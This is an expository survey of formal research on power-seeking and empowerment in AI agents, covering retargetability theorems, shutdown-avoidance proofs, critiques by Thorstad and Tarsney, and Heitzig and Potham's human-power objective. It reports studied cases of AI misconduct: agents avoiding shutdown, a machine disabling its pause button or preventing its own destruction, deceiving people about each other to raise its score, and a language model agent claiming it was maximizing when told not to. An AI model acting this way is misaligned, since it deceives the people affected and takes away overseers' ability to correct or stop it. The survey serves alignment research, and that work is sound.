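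From this they speculate that better training algorithms are generally more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power. In 2022 they thought trained agents were not dangerous because the agents could not learn complicated sequences of actions at all, and they expected this to change as algorithms improved. Their theorem does not establish this, because it applies only to retargetable training processes, and retargetability has to be shown for each one.

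### Goals that training could produce

Turner argued in 2022 that reward changes a network during training but does not necessarily become the goal the network pursues. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) start from this difference between reward and goal in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that the agent learns some goal, and ask which goals are consistent with its behavior in training.

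The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action in each training state has the highest expected reward. In the game CoinRun, for example, an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level, so reaching the coin and reaching the end were both compatible with its training. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

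Krakovna and Kramar consider an agent in a new state, with one action that shuts it down and others that do not. They assume that no training state is reachable from there. Permuting the rewards of unseen states then has no effect on behavior in training, so every permuted goal remains in the set. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose shutdown is optimal for some goal in the set.
2. Choose another state that the agent can reach and keep revisiting. If the agent is patient enough, the discounted number of visits is more than 1, while the model counts only one visit to the shutdown state.
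3. Shutdown can only be optimal if its reward is higher than that of the other state, because all rewards are nonnegative and the agent would collect the other reward more than once.
4. Swap the two rewards. The higher reward is now in the state that the agent can revisit, so shutdown is no longer optimal.

Each state of this kind provides a different swap. With n of them, the theorem gives at least n goals that avoid shutdown for each goal that chooses it, so their share is at least n/(n + 1). Suppose the agent can stay in any of nine rooms, each two steps away. The discounted number of visits to a room is γ/(1 − γ), which is more than 1 if γ is above 1/2. In that case, at least 90% of the goals avoid shutdown.

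To interpret this share as a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training produces a goal and picks it uniformly at random from the set. They list both among their simplifying assumptions. CoinRun gives some reason to doubt the uniform choice. The agent learned to reach a recognizable place and carried this over to new levels, whereas under a uniform choice the rewards of unseen states would have no connection to training. The share could be much lower if learned goals mostly generalize in ways that favor accepting shutdown, or higher if they favor resisting it.

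The proof also reintroduces optimality by comparing optimal policies for the learned goal, starting from a state that the agent never visited in training. The agent must therefore know which states it can reach and revisit in an unfamiliar environment. The theorem assumes this knowledge, which an agent that generalizes well might have.

### Choosing options and being able to use them

Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability results do not require the agent to choose optimally, but their definition of power still depends on optimal value. They say that a trained policy seeks power when it heads for states with high average optimal value. An agent could head for such states under most of its goals and be unable to do much when it arrives.

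A small example shows how much optimal and limited agents can differ. Suppose a room on the left has two labelled doors and a room on the right has ten unlabelled doors. Each of the 12 doors leads to a different permanent end state, with a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent knows which end states are on each side, but it cannot tell which door on the right leads to which end state.

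If the agent heads for the side with its favorite end state, it goes right for 10 goals in 12. This procedure is retargetable, and the right side contains five copies of the options on the left, so the theorem correctly implies that at least five times as many permutations favor the right. In the right room, however, the agent must choose a door at random. Its suboptimal POWER is 1/2 there and 2/3 in the left room, although ordinary POWER is 10/11 on the right and 2/3 on the left. Its average reward is about 0.58 when it heads for the side with its favorite end state, but would be 0.67 if it always went left and picked the better door.

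An agent that takes its own ignorance into account instead compares the better of the two rewards on the left with the average of the ten on the right, and goes left for about 74% of goals. If we count what this agent can bring about, the left room offers two certain outcomes and the right room only an equal chance of ten. Neither room's options then contain a copy of the other's, so the theorem makes no prediction.

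If we know which outcomes a limited agent can be redirected among, the retargetability results therefore support conclusions about which of them it will reach, but not about how much it can achieve once it gets there. Both matter for safety, because an agent that resists shutdown but can do little with its continued operation poses a different problem from one that can pursue almost any goal once it is free to act.

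### Whether optimal agents are a useful simplification

Someone could object that optimal policies are the wrong place to start. In a realistic environment, an optimal policy would respond correctly to every situation, even when the right response depends on facts no one has discovered. No learning process would produce such a policy. Similarly, a table of the best move in every chess position would play perfect chess but would not help us understand how people learn to play well. If optimality and skill are different kinds of thing, results about optimal agents need not hold even approximately for skilled ones.

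The reply is that a simplified model can be useful if the reasons behind its behavior also apply to weaker agents. In the house, the closet is the best final room only if its reward is higher than those of the other two rooms, which is easy to see. A robot that can work this out will avoid the closet for most goals, even if it is far from optimal at everything else. We can predict that it will pass over a clearly worse option without predicting its whole policy.

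This reply works only when the better option is easy to find, and the rare buttons are hidden. Avoiding shutdown may often be easy to find, because an agent that can pursue its goal at all usually needs to keep running. More elaborate ways to gain power depend on what the agent can discover and carry out, and the theorems for optimal policies provide little evidence about that.

### From a tendency to a prediction about AI systems

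In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that power can help with many goals but denies that the theorems support predictions of catastrophe. He distinguishes three claims: that something would help agents achieve their goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

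The theorems allow for agents that are averse to robbery, since a reward function can assign low rewards to states that result from it. But they count these goals as a few of the many possible arrangements of rewards, and Thorstad objects that this ignores the designers. We want to know what will happen given the choices that people actually make when they build a system. Krakovna and Kramar partly address this by considering only goals compatible with training, but they treat those goals as equally likely, which still leaves out whatever designers do to influence how a system generalizes.

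Thorstad also objects to models in which agents are intelligent enough to overcome human resistance but make decisions by simple reinforcement learning, which he considers inadequate even for human thought. Retargetability weakens this objection because it covers many kinds of decision-making, including any choice based only on expected utilities. But we would still have to show that a sophisticated agent's decisions can be redirected in the required way.

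Thorstad and the theorists disagree less about what the mathematics proves. Turner and colleagues say explicitly that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Thorstad argues that the remaining steps to that conclusion need separate arguments, for example that technical fixes would fail or that advanced systems would lack moral motivation.

### Situations that no measure of power can rank

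*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) gives a more general treatment, replacing rewards over time with decision trees that end in final outcomes. The agent maximizes expected utility, but its utility function is unknown. Tarsney assumes only that all permutations of utilities are equally likely, that no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and that the agent almost surely prefers some outcomes to others.

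In each situation, the agent can bring about a set of probability distributions over outcomes, called lotteries. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first set also extends the second in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the first situation. Real choices rarely have this form, because most actions close off some possibilities. Tarsney therefore looks for a ranking that covers every pair of situations, and proves that no such ranking can always predict which one the agent is more likely to choose.

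His counterexample has four outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. An agent that likes every outcome except one gets an expected utility of 1 by ruling out the bad one, and 5/6 by raising the probability of an outcome it likes. An agent that likes only one outcome gets 1/3 by ruling out another, and 1/2 by raising the probability of its favorite. So neither situation is better for both agents.

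POWER can still assign each situation a number because it averages over a particular distribution of goals. With independent, uniform utilities, the average in Tarsney's example is exactly 0.6 in both situations. Distributions with mostly satisfied agents and those with mostly dissatisfied agents break this tie in opposite directions. The ranking therefore depends on the distribution of goals, even though the agent is perfectly rational and knows its options.

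Tarsney finds the theory more predictive when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. An agent with almost any goal would prefer this to a much weaker position, unless getting it means giving up a lot or the alternative is already attractive. He expects the theory to be much less predictive in a world where many agents compete and none can hope for that much control.

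Tarsney's lotteries also allow for limited knowledge, which permutations of rewards among states do not. An agent with one attempt at the safe can choose any probability of opening it from 0 to 1 if it can learn the code first, but otherwise at most 0.001. Information therefore enlarges the set of lotteries, and Tarsney treats seeking information as a case of seeking power. But his agent still finds the best strategy in the tree without effort, so under his theory it would have full control of the safe even if it had to work out the code from the billionth prime number.

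## Power of agents with habits, noise and mistaken beliefs

Suboptimal POWER can describe a limited agent, but only if someone supplies the policy the agent would follow for every goal. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, derive these policies for people from a simple model of human choice. They use the model to calculate a person's power and propose that AI systems should aim to preserve and increase it. Their *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (August 2026) derives most of the formula from axioms.

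### How the measure works

A goal in this model is a set of states, such as all the states in which a safe is open. Heitzig and Potham don't try to find out which goal a person has. They consider a wide range of possible goals and calculate how likely the person would be to attain each one if they pursued it. There are four steps:

1. For each goal, estimate how good each action looks to the person. The person has fixed beliefs about what other people do, for example that other drivers keep to the right. The person also assumes that the robot will take whichever of its available actions is worst for the goal. The value Q of an action is the probability of attaining the goal under these assumptions.
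2. Predict what the person does. With probability ν, the person follows a habit. Otherwise, the person is Boltzmann-rational, and β sets how strongly Q governs the choice.
3. Calculate the probability V that this behavior attains the goal, given what the robot will actually do and how it expects other people to behave.
4. Raise V to the power ζ for each goal, add up the results and take the base-2 logarithm.

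In symbols, the probability π(a) that the person takes action a, and the person's power W, are

$$\pi(a)=\nu\,\pi^0(a)+(1-\nu)\frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(b)}},\qquad W=\log_2\sum_g V_g^{\,\zeta}$$

Here π⁰ is the habit and g runs over the goals. The parameter ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham usually set it to 2. Goals that take longer to attain also count for slightly less, but most of the examples below leave out this discount.

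Suppose a person has two buttons and knows that one makes the robot do task A and the other task B. The right button has a Q of 1 and the wrong button a Q of 0. If β is about 2.2, then e^β is 9, and a person without habits presses the right button nine times in ten. The sum is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62, which gives a power of 0.70 bits, compared with 1 bit for a perfectly rational person.

If the person presses the first button out of habit one time in five, their chance of getting A when they want it rises to 0.92, but their chance of getting B when they want it falls to 0.72. Their power drops to 0.45 bits.

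### Why the calculation uses two values

The person's own estimate, Q, determines only what the person does. The score uses V, the robot's best estimate of the results of those actions. If the score used Q instead, someone who wrongly believed that every button worked would count as powerful.

Suppose the robot plans to respond reliably to the two buttons, but hasn't told the person which button leads to which task. From the person's point of view, either button could lead to the wrong task, so both have a Q of 0 whatever the goal. The person presses one at random and gets the task they want half the time. The sum is 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2, which gives a power of −1 bit.

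If the robot does task A without waiting for the person, A is certain and B is impossible, so the power is 0 bits. If it labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, the power is 0.70 bits, as before. A robot designed to get a high score will therefore commit if the person presses the right button more than about 71% of the time, because committing scores higher than doing A immediately only when 2p² is greater than 1.

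Heitzig and Potham explain that the person's pessimism about the robot is meant to give the robot a reason to restrict its future behavior in ways people can rely on, not to be realistic. The 2026 version takes the model of human behavior as an input that someone else must provide, and an appendix gives the mixture of habit and Boltzmann-rational choice as one example.

### The axioms behind the formula

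The axioms begin with a person's ability C to attain a single goal. C depends only on how likely each course of events is. It is 1 if the person has already attained the goal, 0 if they have no chance of attaining it, and between 0 and 1 otherwise. C must also be calculable from its values in the next states, and it must rise when any of those values rises. These conditions, with an independence condition like the one in expected utility theory, make C an increasing function of an average over next states.

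These axioms don't determine the exact function. Heitzig and Potham make what they call a pragmatic choice and take the simplest option, which multiplies the average of the next values by a discount factor. C is then the discounted probability of attaining the goal. A second set of axioms governs how to combine the abilities for all goals into one number.

| Axiom | What it implies |
|---|---|
| All goals count alike, more ability on any goal means more power, goals that are equally attainable in two states don't affect their ranking, and unreachable goals add nothing | Power is an increasing function of a sum with one term per goal |
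| Moving ability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power | Each term is a convex function of C |
| Discounting every goal equally never changes a ranking | Each term is proportional to C^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
| Power over two unrelated situations is the sum of the power over each | The outer function is a logarithm |

The third axiom works because multiplying every C by 0.9 multiplies every term by 0.9^ζ, which preserves the order. Taking the logarithm of each C would also preserve the order, but the logarithm of 0 is undefined, so this fails for unreachable goals. The fourth axiom assumes that the person acts independently in the two situations. The probability of attaining a goal in each is then the product of the separate probabilities, so the sums multiply too, and the logarithm turns their product into a sum.

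The second axiom is the easiest to dispute. With ζ at 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, while a person who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham want this because it gives a machine a reason to reduce uncertainty. But the score then depends on predictability as well as control. A person who cannot influence the outcome has −1 bit if a coin toss decides it and 0 bits if it is fixed.

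The argument for setting ζ to exactly 2 is based on symmetry. With k possible outcomes, full control gives log₂ k bits, a fixed outcome gives 0, and a random outcome that the person can't influence gives −log₂ k. The 2026 version avoids negative scores in general by requiring every state, including the present one, to belong to some goal, so that at least one goal is always attained.

### Comparison with empowerment

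Suppose a person makes a single choice, every outcome is a separate goal, and ζ is 1. If the person is fully rational, they attain each outcome s with the highest probability that any action gives it. Call the sum of these highest probabilities Z. Heitzig and Potham prove that the person's power, log₂ Z, is at least their empowerment:

$$I(A;S')\;\le\;\sum_a p(a)\sum_s P(s\mid a)\log_2\frac{P(s\mid a)}{q(s)}\;\le\;\log_2 Z,\qquad q(s)=\frac{\max_a P(s\mid a)}{Z}$$

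The first inequality holds for any reference distribution q, because mutual information is the smallest value the middle expression can take. The second holds because P(s | a) never exceeds its maximum over actions, so the fraction never exceeds Z. For ζ above 1, the same bound applies to a version of empowerment that subtracts a penalty for uncertain results. The proof covers single choices, and Heitzig and Potham conjecture that similar inequalities hold for sequences of choices.

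The inequality can fail if the person makes mistakes. Suppose a person always presses the right one of two buttons, but the buttons do the wrong task 10% of the time. With ζ at 1, the person's power is 0.85 bits and their empowerment is 0.53 bits. If the buttons work but the person presses the wrong one 10% of the time, their power is still 0.85 bits, but their empowerment rises to 1 bit. Empowerment reflects noise in the world but not in the person, whereas Heitzig and Potham's measure treats them alike.

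### When more options mean less power

Suppose a person has n options, each leading to a different possible goal. If e^β = 9, the right option has weight 9 and each of the others has weight 1, so the person picks the right one with probability 9/(n + 8). If ζ = 2, the sum over goals is 81n/(n + 8)². The table compares this person with someone who makes a mistake 10% of the time however many options there are, and with someone who is fully rational.

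| Options | Chance of picking the right one (Boltzmann) | Power (Boltzmann) | Power (10% error rate) | Power (rational) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 0.70 bits | 0.70 bits | 1 bit |
| 4 | 75% | 1.17 bits | 1.70 bits | 2 bits |
| 8 | 56% | 1.34 bits | 2.70 bits | 3 bits |
| 16 | 38% | 1.17 bits | 3.70 bits | 4 bits |
| 32 | 23% | 0.70 bits | 4.70 bits | 5 bits |

The Boltzmann-rational person has the most power with eight options. Heitzig and Potham give the general formula for the number of options that maximizes power, (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With 64 options, the person has 0 bits, the same as with only one option. With 100 options, they have about −0.5 bits, so a machine that maximizes their power and must offer either 100 options or one would offer one.

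This result assumes that ζ is above 1 and that every additional option makes a mistake more likely. If ζ is 1, the sum is 9n/(n + 8), which keeps rising toward 9, so extra options always help a little. If the error rate is fixed, each doubling of the options adds a full bit.

Neither model of error fits every choice. A person looking for a name in an alphabetical list of 1,000 will usually find it, but the Boltzmann formula with e^β at 9 gives them less than a 1% chance. The formula fits better when the options are hard to tell apart, as with hundreds of similar insurance policies.

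The way a machine presents the options also matters. Suppose it replaces a list of 32 with five yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the remaining outcomes. The same Boltzmann-rational person now reaches the right outcome 42% of the time and has about 2.5 bits of power. They answer the first question correctly 77% of the time and the last 90%, because they gain less from a correct first answer when they may still make a mistake later.

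### A machine that protects human power

To turn the measure into an objective for a machine, Heitzig and Potham combine the power of everyone the machine affects. In the simplest version, the machine calculates 1/2^W for each person and tries to keep the total low, now and in the future. Taking away one person's last choice between two options raises their term from 1/2 to 1. Giving more power to one other person who already has at least 1 bit can never make up for this, because it lowers the total by less than 1/2. But raising two others from 1 bit to 3 bits would, so the objective does not always protect a person's last choice.

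The toy examples in both papers suggest that such a machine would make commitments, as with the labelled buttons, limit the number of options it offers to people who make mistakes, and sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, makes mistakes at the same rate when confirming, and discounts each step by 0.99. According to the 2026 version, the machine should ask for confirmation once. This raises the person's ability to get what they want from 0.89 to 0.96, and a second confirmation would lower it slightly because of the delay. Two confirmations were best in the 2025 calculation because it didn't discount the first round of questions.

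Heitzig and Potham also expect the machine to share useful information, teach skills and improve people's judgment, but they call this an intuition and do not prove it. They tested the 2025 objective in a small grid world, where a locked door kept a simulated person from reaching part of the grid. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, although it had no information about the person's goal cell. The robot and the simulation used the same model of the person, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when that model is wrong.

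Some of the predicted behavior is less welcome. The machine would usually prevent people from destroying it, because it could not help them once destroyed. It would leave its pause button working only if it expected people to use it rarely. In one simulation, the machine's help raises a person's baseline score from 90 to 100, and the machine disables the pause button if it expects the person to press it with a probability above about 1/11 at each step. The calculation does not distinguish between pressing the button by mistake and for a good reason.

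The machine could also withhold an option to protect a person's future power. Heitzig and Potham consider a pill that would put someone in a permanent coma. Having the pill slightly increases the person's power, because it gives them one more thing they can do. But if the person has the equivalent of 100 attainable goals and the machine uses a discount factor of 0.99 per step, it provides the pill only if the chance that they will take it is below about one in a million.

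The objective requires a program that calculates these scores from an explicit model of the world, which is different from telling a language model to empower people. Heitzig informally tried telling a language model agent to increase human empowerment but not maximize it, and the agent often told people that it was maximizing anyway. He doubts that anyone can verify the safety of a system that learns how to make its decisions.

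### Whose model of human error

The score depends on an estimate of how people make mistakes, which can strongly affect what the machine does. Heitzig and Potham suggest a range of values for β that corresponds to error rates between 0.1% and 5%. With ζ at 2, the best number of options is 999 at an error rate of 0.1% and 19 at 5%.

The machine's calculation of power also doesn't reveal errors in its estimate of e^β. Suppose e^β is 9, but the machine estimates it at 20. The machine offers 19 options and calculates that the person has 2.4 bits of power. In fact, the person picks the right option one time in three and has 1.1 bits, less than the 1.34 bits they would have with eight options. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who use a related measure, note that their results apply to real people only as far as the model of human behavior is accurate.

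Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce world models that are convenient but inaccurate, and call this "wishful thinking." If the same training process shapes both the machine's model of people and its decisions, the easiest way to get a higher score may be to overestimate how capable people are. They suggest averaging over a range of possible values for β. This helps if the machine is uncertain about β, but not if the whole range is too high.

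The list of goals creates a similar difficulty. A person who can go to either the kitchen or the study has 1 bit of power. If the modeller lists three versions of the kitchen as separate goals, all of which the person attains by going there, the same person has 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this problem and suggest treating every state of the world model as one goal, but the score then depends on which states the modeller chooses.

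Measures that assume optimal agents need no model of human error, but they give 5 bits to anyone choosing among 32 options, while the two models of error in the table give 0.70 and 4.70 bits. Choosing among these values requires evidence about how people handle the particular decision, which the formula cannot provide.

### Changing the person instead of the situation

Because the score depends on the person as well as the situation, a machine can raise it by changing either. Heitzig and Potham allow β to vary between states and note that the machine then has a reason to prefer states in which people choose more accurately. With eight options, raising e^β from 9 to 20 increases a person's power from 1.34 to 2.13 bits. Changing the number of options could not increase it as much. The machine could make the person more accurate by explaining the options clearly, letting them sleep, or giving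 them a drug that sharpens their attention. The formula does not distinguish between these methods.

Habits raise a harder problem. Suppose someone keeping a religious fast turns down food out of habit. The habit lowers their chance of attaining any goal that involves eating during the fast, so it lowers their measured power. A machine could raise their score by weakening the habit, even if they value it, because the formula is designed to leave out what the person wants.

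The machine may even have a reason to deceive people. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, two people each have one goal, and each can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each attains their goal with probability 3/4. If only one defects, that person succeeds for certain and the other with probability 1/3. If both defect, each succeeds with probability 1/6. Each person therefore has reason to do the opposite of what they expect the other to do.

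If both people have correct beliefs and act on them, one cooperates and the other defects. But if the machine convinces each that the other will defect, both cooperate. With ζ = 2, the total the machine tries to minimize is 10 under the correct beliefs and about 3.6 under the false ones, so it prefers the false beliefs. Their chances of success also add up to 1.5 when both people cooperate, compared with about 1.33 when only one does. Heitzig and Potham say that this gain might justify the deception.

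Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe about each other and how they actually behave. This would discourage deceiving people about each other's behavior, but it wouldn't protect a person's habits or limit how the machine improves the person's accuracy. Another option is to calculate the score with the person's present habits and present β, so that changing them wouldn't raise the score. But then teaching the person to make better decisions, which Heitzig and Potham hope the machine will do, wouldn't raise it either. To encourage teaching and discourage manipulation, the objective would have to distinguish acceptable ways of changing a person from unacceptable ones, and a measure based only on the probability of attaining goals cannot do this.

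## Influence an agent could have and influence it does have

Heitzig and Potham's measure requires a list of goals and a model of how people make mistakes. Empowerment requires neither, because it measures only how much information, in bits, an agent's actions can transmit to its later observations. But it is calculated using the action probabilities that maximize this amount, so a real agent's influence can be much smaller. Several variants are meant to reflect more closely what a particular agent knows, does or is able to do.

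### The distribution behind the maximum

In communication theory, the capacity of a channel, such as a noisy telephone line, is the most information a sender can get through it. Empowerment treats the agent's actions as the message sent and its later observations as the message received. The calculation gives the possible action sequences the probabilities that make the observations as informative as possible about which sequence the agent chose.

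With these probabilities, a robot in the hall of the five-room house goes to the closet, the kitchen and the study a third of the time each. A robot with a goal has no reason to behave like this. If it wants to be in the kitchen, it goes there every time, and its actions then carry 0 bits because the result never varies.

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, call the maximizing distribution a probing policy and distinguish it from the policy that controls the agent. Even an agent whose only aim is to gain empowerment does not follow its probing policy. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) includes, for comparison, an agent programmed to calculate the empowerment of every state it could reach next and move to the one with the most. In the house, such an agent would always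 move from the hall to the landing, which has 1 bit of empowerment, rather than the closet, which has 0.

### Potential, actual, objective and subjective

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, separate two choices that the formula combines. One is which probabilities to use for the effects of actions. Using the true dynamics gives objective empowerment, and using the agent's beliefs about them gives subjective empowerment.

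The other choice is whether the agent may pick any distribution over its actions, which gives potential empowerment, or is restricted by its goals and preferences, which gives actual empowerment. Wilson and colleagues illustrate this with a football player with the ball. The player could send it in many directions, so potential empowerment is high. But in front of an open goal, a player who wants to score has only one thing to do, so actual empowerment is lower.

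Wilson and colleagues would prefer to measure what the agent can really do, which they call true empowerment. This would have to account for mistaken beliefs and the agent's goals, and they say they have no definition that tells us how to calculate it.

To see what such a definition would need, suppose the agent has one attempt at the safe with 1,000 codes, and the keypad also has a button marked "bolt" that locks the safe permanently. Under the true dynamics, the agent's empowerment is still 1 bit, whatever it knows.

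An agent that doesn't know the code believes that any code has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening the safe and that the "bolt" button has none. By these beliefs, its empowerment is

$$\log_2\!\big(1+0.001\times 0.999^{999}\big)\approx 0.0005\ \text{bits}$$

Without the button, the agent's subjective empowerment would be 0, like the safe's context-free empowerment. Under the distribution that gives 0.0005 bits, the agent tries a random code about 37% of the time and bolts the safe the other 63%, but an agent that wanted the contents would never bolt it. Once the agent learns the code, its subjective empowerment rises to 1 bit.

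| Agent | Empowerment by the true dynamics | Empowerment by the agent's beliefs | Chance of opening the safe if it tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know the code | 1 bit | 0.0005 bits | 0.1% |
| Knows the code | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |
| Wrongly believes the code is 123 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0% |

The agent in the last row has 1 bit by either calculation, but the safe ends up locked whatever it tries to do. We could fix this by using the agent's beliefs to predict its actions and the true dynamics to predict the results, as Heitzig and Potham do. This agent would then have 0 bits.

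However, the same fix fails if two unlabelled buttons replace the keypad, one to open the safe and one to bolt it. An agent that doesn't know which is which might press one at random. Its choice completely determines the outcome, so anyone who knows the wiring would calculate a full bit of influence, but the agent cannot use this influence to get what it wants. Mutual information measures how much the outcome depends on the action, not whether the agent can choose the outcome.

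Replacing the true dynamics with the agent's beliefs can reverse the ranking of two situations. Suppose three of the 1,000 codes each open a different compartment and the rest leave the safe bolted. With these four possible outcomes, the keypad gives 2 bits of influence under the true dynamics, while two labelled buttons give 1 bit. For an agent that knows none of the codes, the buttons still give 1 bit, but the keypad gives almost none.

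### A maze with a cue

Wilson and colleagues tested how knowledge affects empowerment in a simulated T-maze, a common task in computational psychiatry. Their agent is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to get observations it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty.

The agent acts twice and has three actions. Left and Right lead to the two arms of the maze. One arm has cheese and the other gives a shock, and the two arrangements are equally likely. The third action takes the agent to a cue that shows which arm has the cheese. The arms are traps, so an agent that enters one keeps seeing the same thing whatever it does next. The agent plans only one step ahead, but it goes to the cue first because the cue reduces its uncertainty.

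Wilson and colleagues calculated subjective potential empowerment at three points:

- At the start, it is 1 bit. Left and Right both lead to cheese half the time and a shock half the time, so the agent cannot distinguish them by their results. It effectively has two actions.
- In either arm, it is 0 bits, because every action has the same result.
- After the cue, it is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, because the agent now expects a different observation from each action.

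They conclude that an agent that explores to reduce its uncertainty gains empowerment without having to pursue it as a separate aim.

The gain depends on treating the location of the cheese as unknown. Wilson and colleagues set the agent's beliefs equal to the true probabilities of the task, so subjective and objective empowerment are the same. But those probabilities average over both arrangements of the maze. If we include the location of the cheese in the state, as in the MDP version of the safe, each of the three actions leads to a different observation at the start. The agent's empowerment is then 1.585 bits both before and after it visits the cue, because the cue changes what the agent knows but not the effects of its actions.

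Empowerment also depends on how we divide up observations. In a standard software version of the maze, an observation combines the agent's position, its reward and the cue, which gives 24 combinations. Each action leads to a different set of combinations, so empowerment is already at its maximum at the start. Wilson and colleagues designed a simpler maze to avoid this, and suggest counting only the kinds of observation that the agent has preferences about.

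By contrast, Wilson and colleagues give 0 bits of actual empowerment throughout to an agent that likes cheese, because it always visits the cue and then goes to the cheese. They consider actual empowerment too narrow for a general claim about exploration. It also tends to be higher for agents that behave unpredictably. An agent that picks among the three actions at random has about 0.92 bits at the start, although it gets the cheese much less often than the agent that likes cheese.

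### Influence under the agent's own behavior

Actual empowerment can still be useful when we want to help someone and can only observe what they do. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use a measure of this kind, which they call effective empowerment, to train assistants:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(a_t;s^+\mid s_t)\Big]$$

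Here π_H is the person's policy and π_R is the assistant's. The person's action at step t is a_t, and s⁺ is the state at a randomly chosen later time, with nearer times more likely. The formula uses the person's actual behavior rather than a maximum over the person's actions. The assistant tries to increase the total by changing its own policy.

Effective empowerment can rank two places differently from potential empowerment. Suppose every door leads to a different room. In one place, a person has two doors and uses them equally often, which gives 1 bit by either measure. In another, they have four doors but use one 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. Their potential empowerment there is 2 bits, but their effective empowerment is only 0.24 bits. An assistant that maximizes effective empowerment would therefore prefer the place with two doors. This may be right if the person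 doesn't know where the other three doors lead, but not if they simply like the room behind their favorite, although effective empowerment is the same in both cases.

Myers and colleagues prove a link between effective empowerment and how well people achieve their goals. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with parameter β, then for γ close enough to 1,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}$$

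where 𝒥 is the person's average reward over many possible goals and e is about 2.718. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees at least a certain average reward. Increasing it raises this guaranteed minimum but need not raise the reward itself. The proof also assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states and that some pair of policies makes every state reachable. It says nothing about how well the person does on the one goal they actually have.

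This matters because achieving many goals reduces a person's options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has fewer vacation choices after having a child, and say that assistants should not prevent families from having children for this reason.

In tests with simulated people in a grid world, the assistant moved blocks while the person walked to a goal. With two blocks, the new method eventually did about as well as an earlier one that estimated empowerment from how widely random actions spread the person's final positions. With more blocks, the new method did much better, and the earlier one did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

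They also tested the new method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated cook trained to imitate human players. In the Cramped Room kitchen, it scored about 91, compared with 69 for a random assistant and 5 for the earlier method. These results show that effective empowerment can be a useful training signal, at least with simulated people, but not that it correctly measures how much influence someone has.

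### Reacting to what happens

The usual calculation of empowerment covers only fixed sequences of actions. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, argue that this can badly underestimate the empowerment of an agent that watches what happens and adjusts. They replace fixed sequences with options, policies the agent follows until it decides to stop, and measure how much information the final state gives about which option the agent chose.

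The main example is a grid world with a narrow corridor that leads to an open square with a floor colored like a chessboard. On one color, only moves left and right are safe, and on the other, only moves up and down. A wrong move sends the agent back to a corner of the corridor, where it stays for a long time. A safe move sometimes fails and leaves the agent where it was.

An agent that commits to a sequence of actions in advance soon loses track of which color it is on and makes a wrong move. Gregor and colleagues calculated the exact empowerment for sequences of one to six actions. It was highest in the corridor, while in the square it was low and fell as the sequences got longer. An agent that looks at the floor before each move can travel safely around the square, so it has more control there than in the corridor, the reverse of the ranking for fixed sequences.

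Another experiment added random pushes to ordinary grid worlds and trained one agent to react and another to follow fixed sequences of actions. The table shows roughly how many places each agent could reliably reach.

| Environment | Steps | Fixed sequences | Reacting to events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid, 6 × 6 | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Open grid, 10 × 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
| Four rooms, 9 × 9 | 9 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
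| Four rooms, 15 × 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms, 25 × 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

The ranking of the environments also changes. With fixed sequences, the smallest four-room world scores below the 6 × 6 open grid, but an agent that reacts has more control in the four-room world than in the grid.

If an agent knows where it starts and chance plays no part, it can achieve as much with a fixed sequence of actions as it can by reacting to what it observes. Fixed sequences are also a fair description of an agent that cannot observe its surroundings while it acts. For any other agent in an uncertain world, a measure based on fixed sequences understates the agent's influence by an amount that varies from place to place.

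Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, calculate empowerment using fixed action sequences and the agent's own beliefs. Their agent lives in a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners, and it must visit a source to see whether it has food. The calculation considers every sequence of five actions but not how the agent might respond to what it sees on the way. The agent found one source and stayed near it.

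This behavior may come from the five-step horizon used in the calculation and not from empowerment itself. The two sources are eight steps apart, so five-step sequences that start at one cannot reach the other. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote mention a ten-step horizon but consider it too computationally demanding. With five actions, the longer horizon would increase the number of sequences from 3,125 to almost 10 million.

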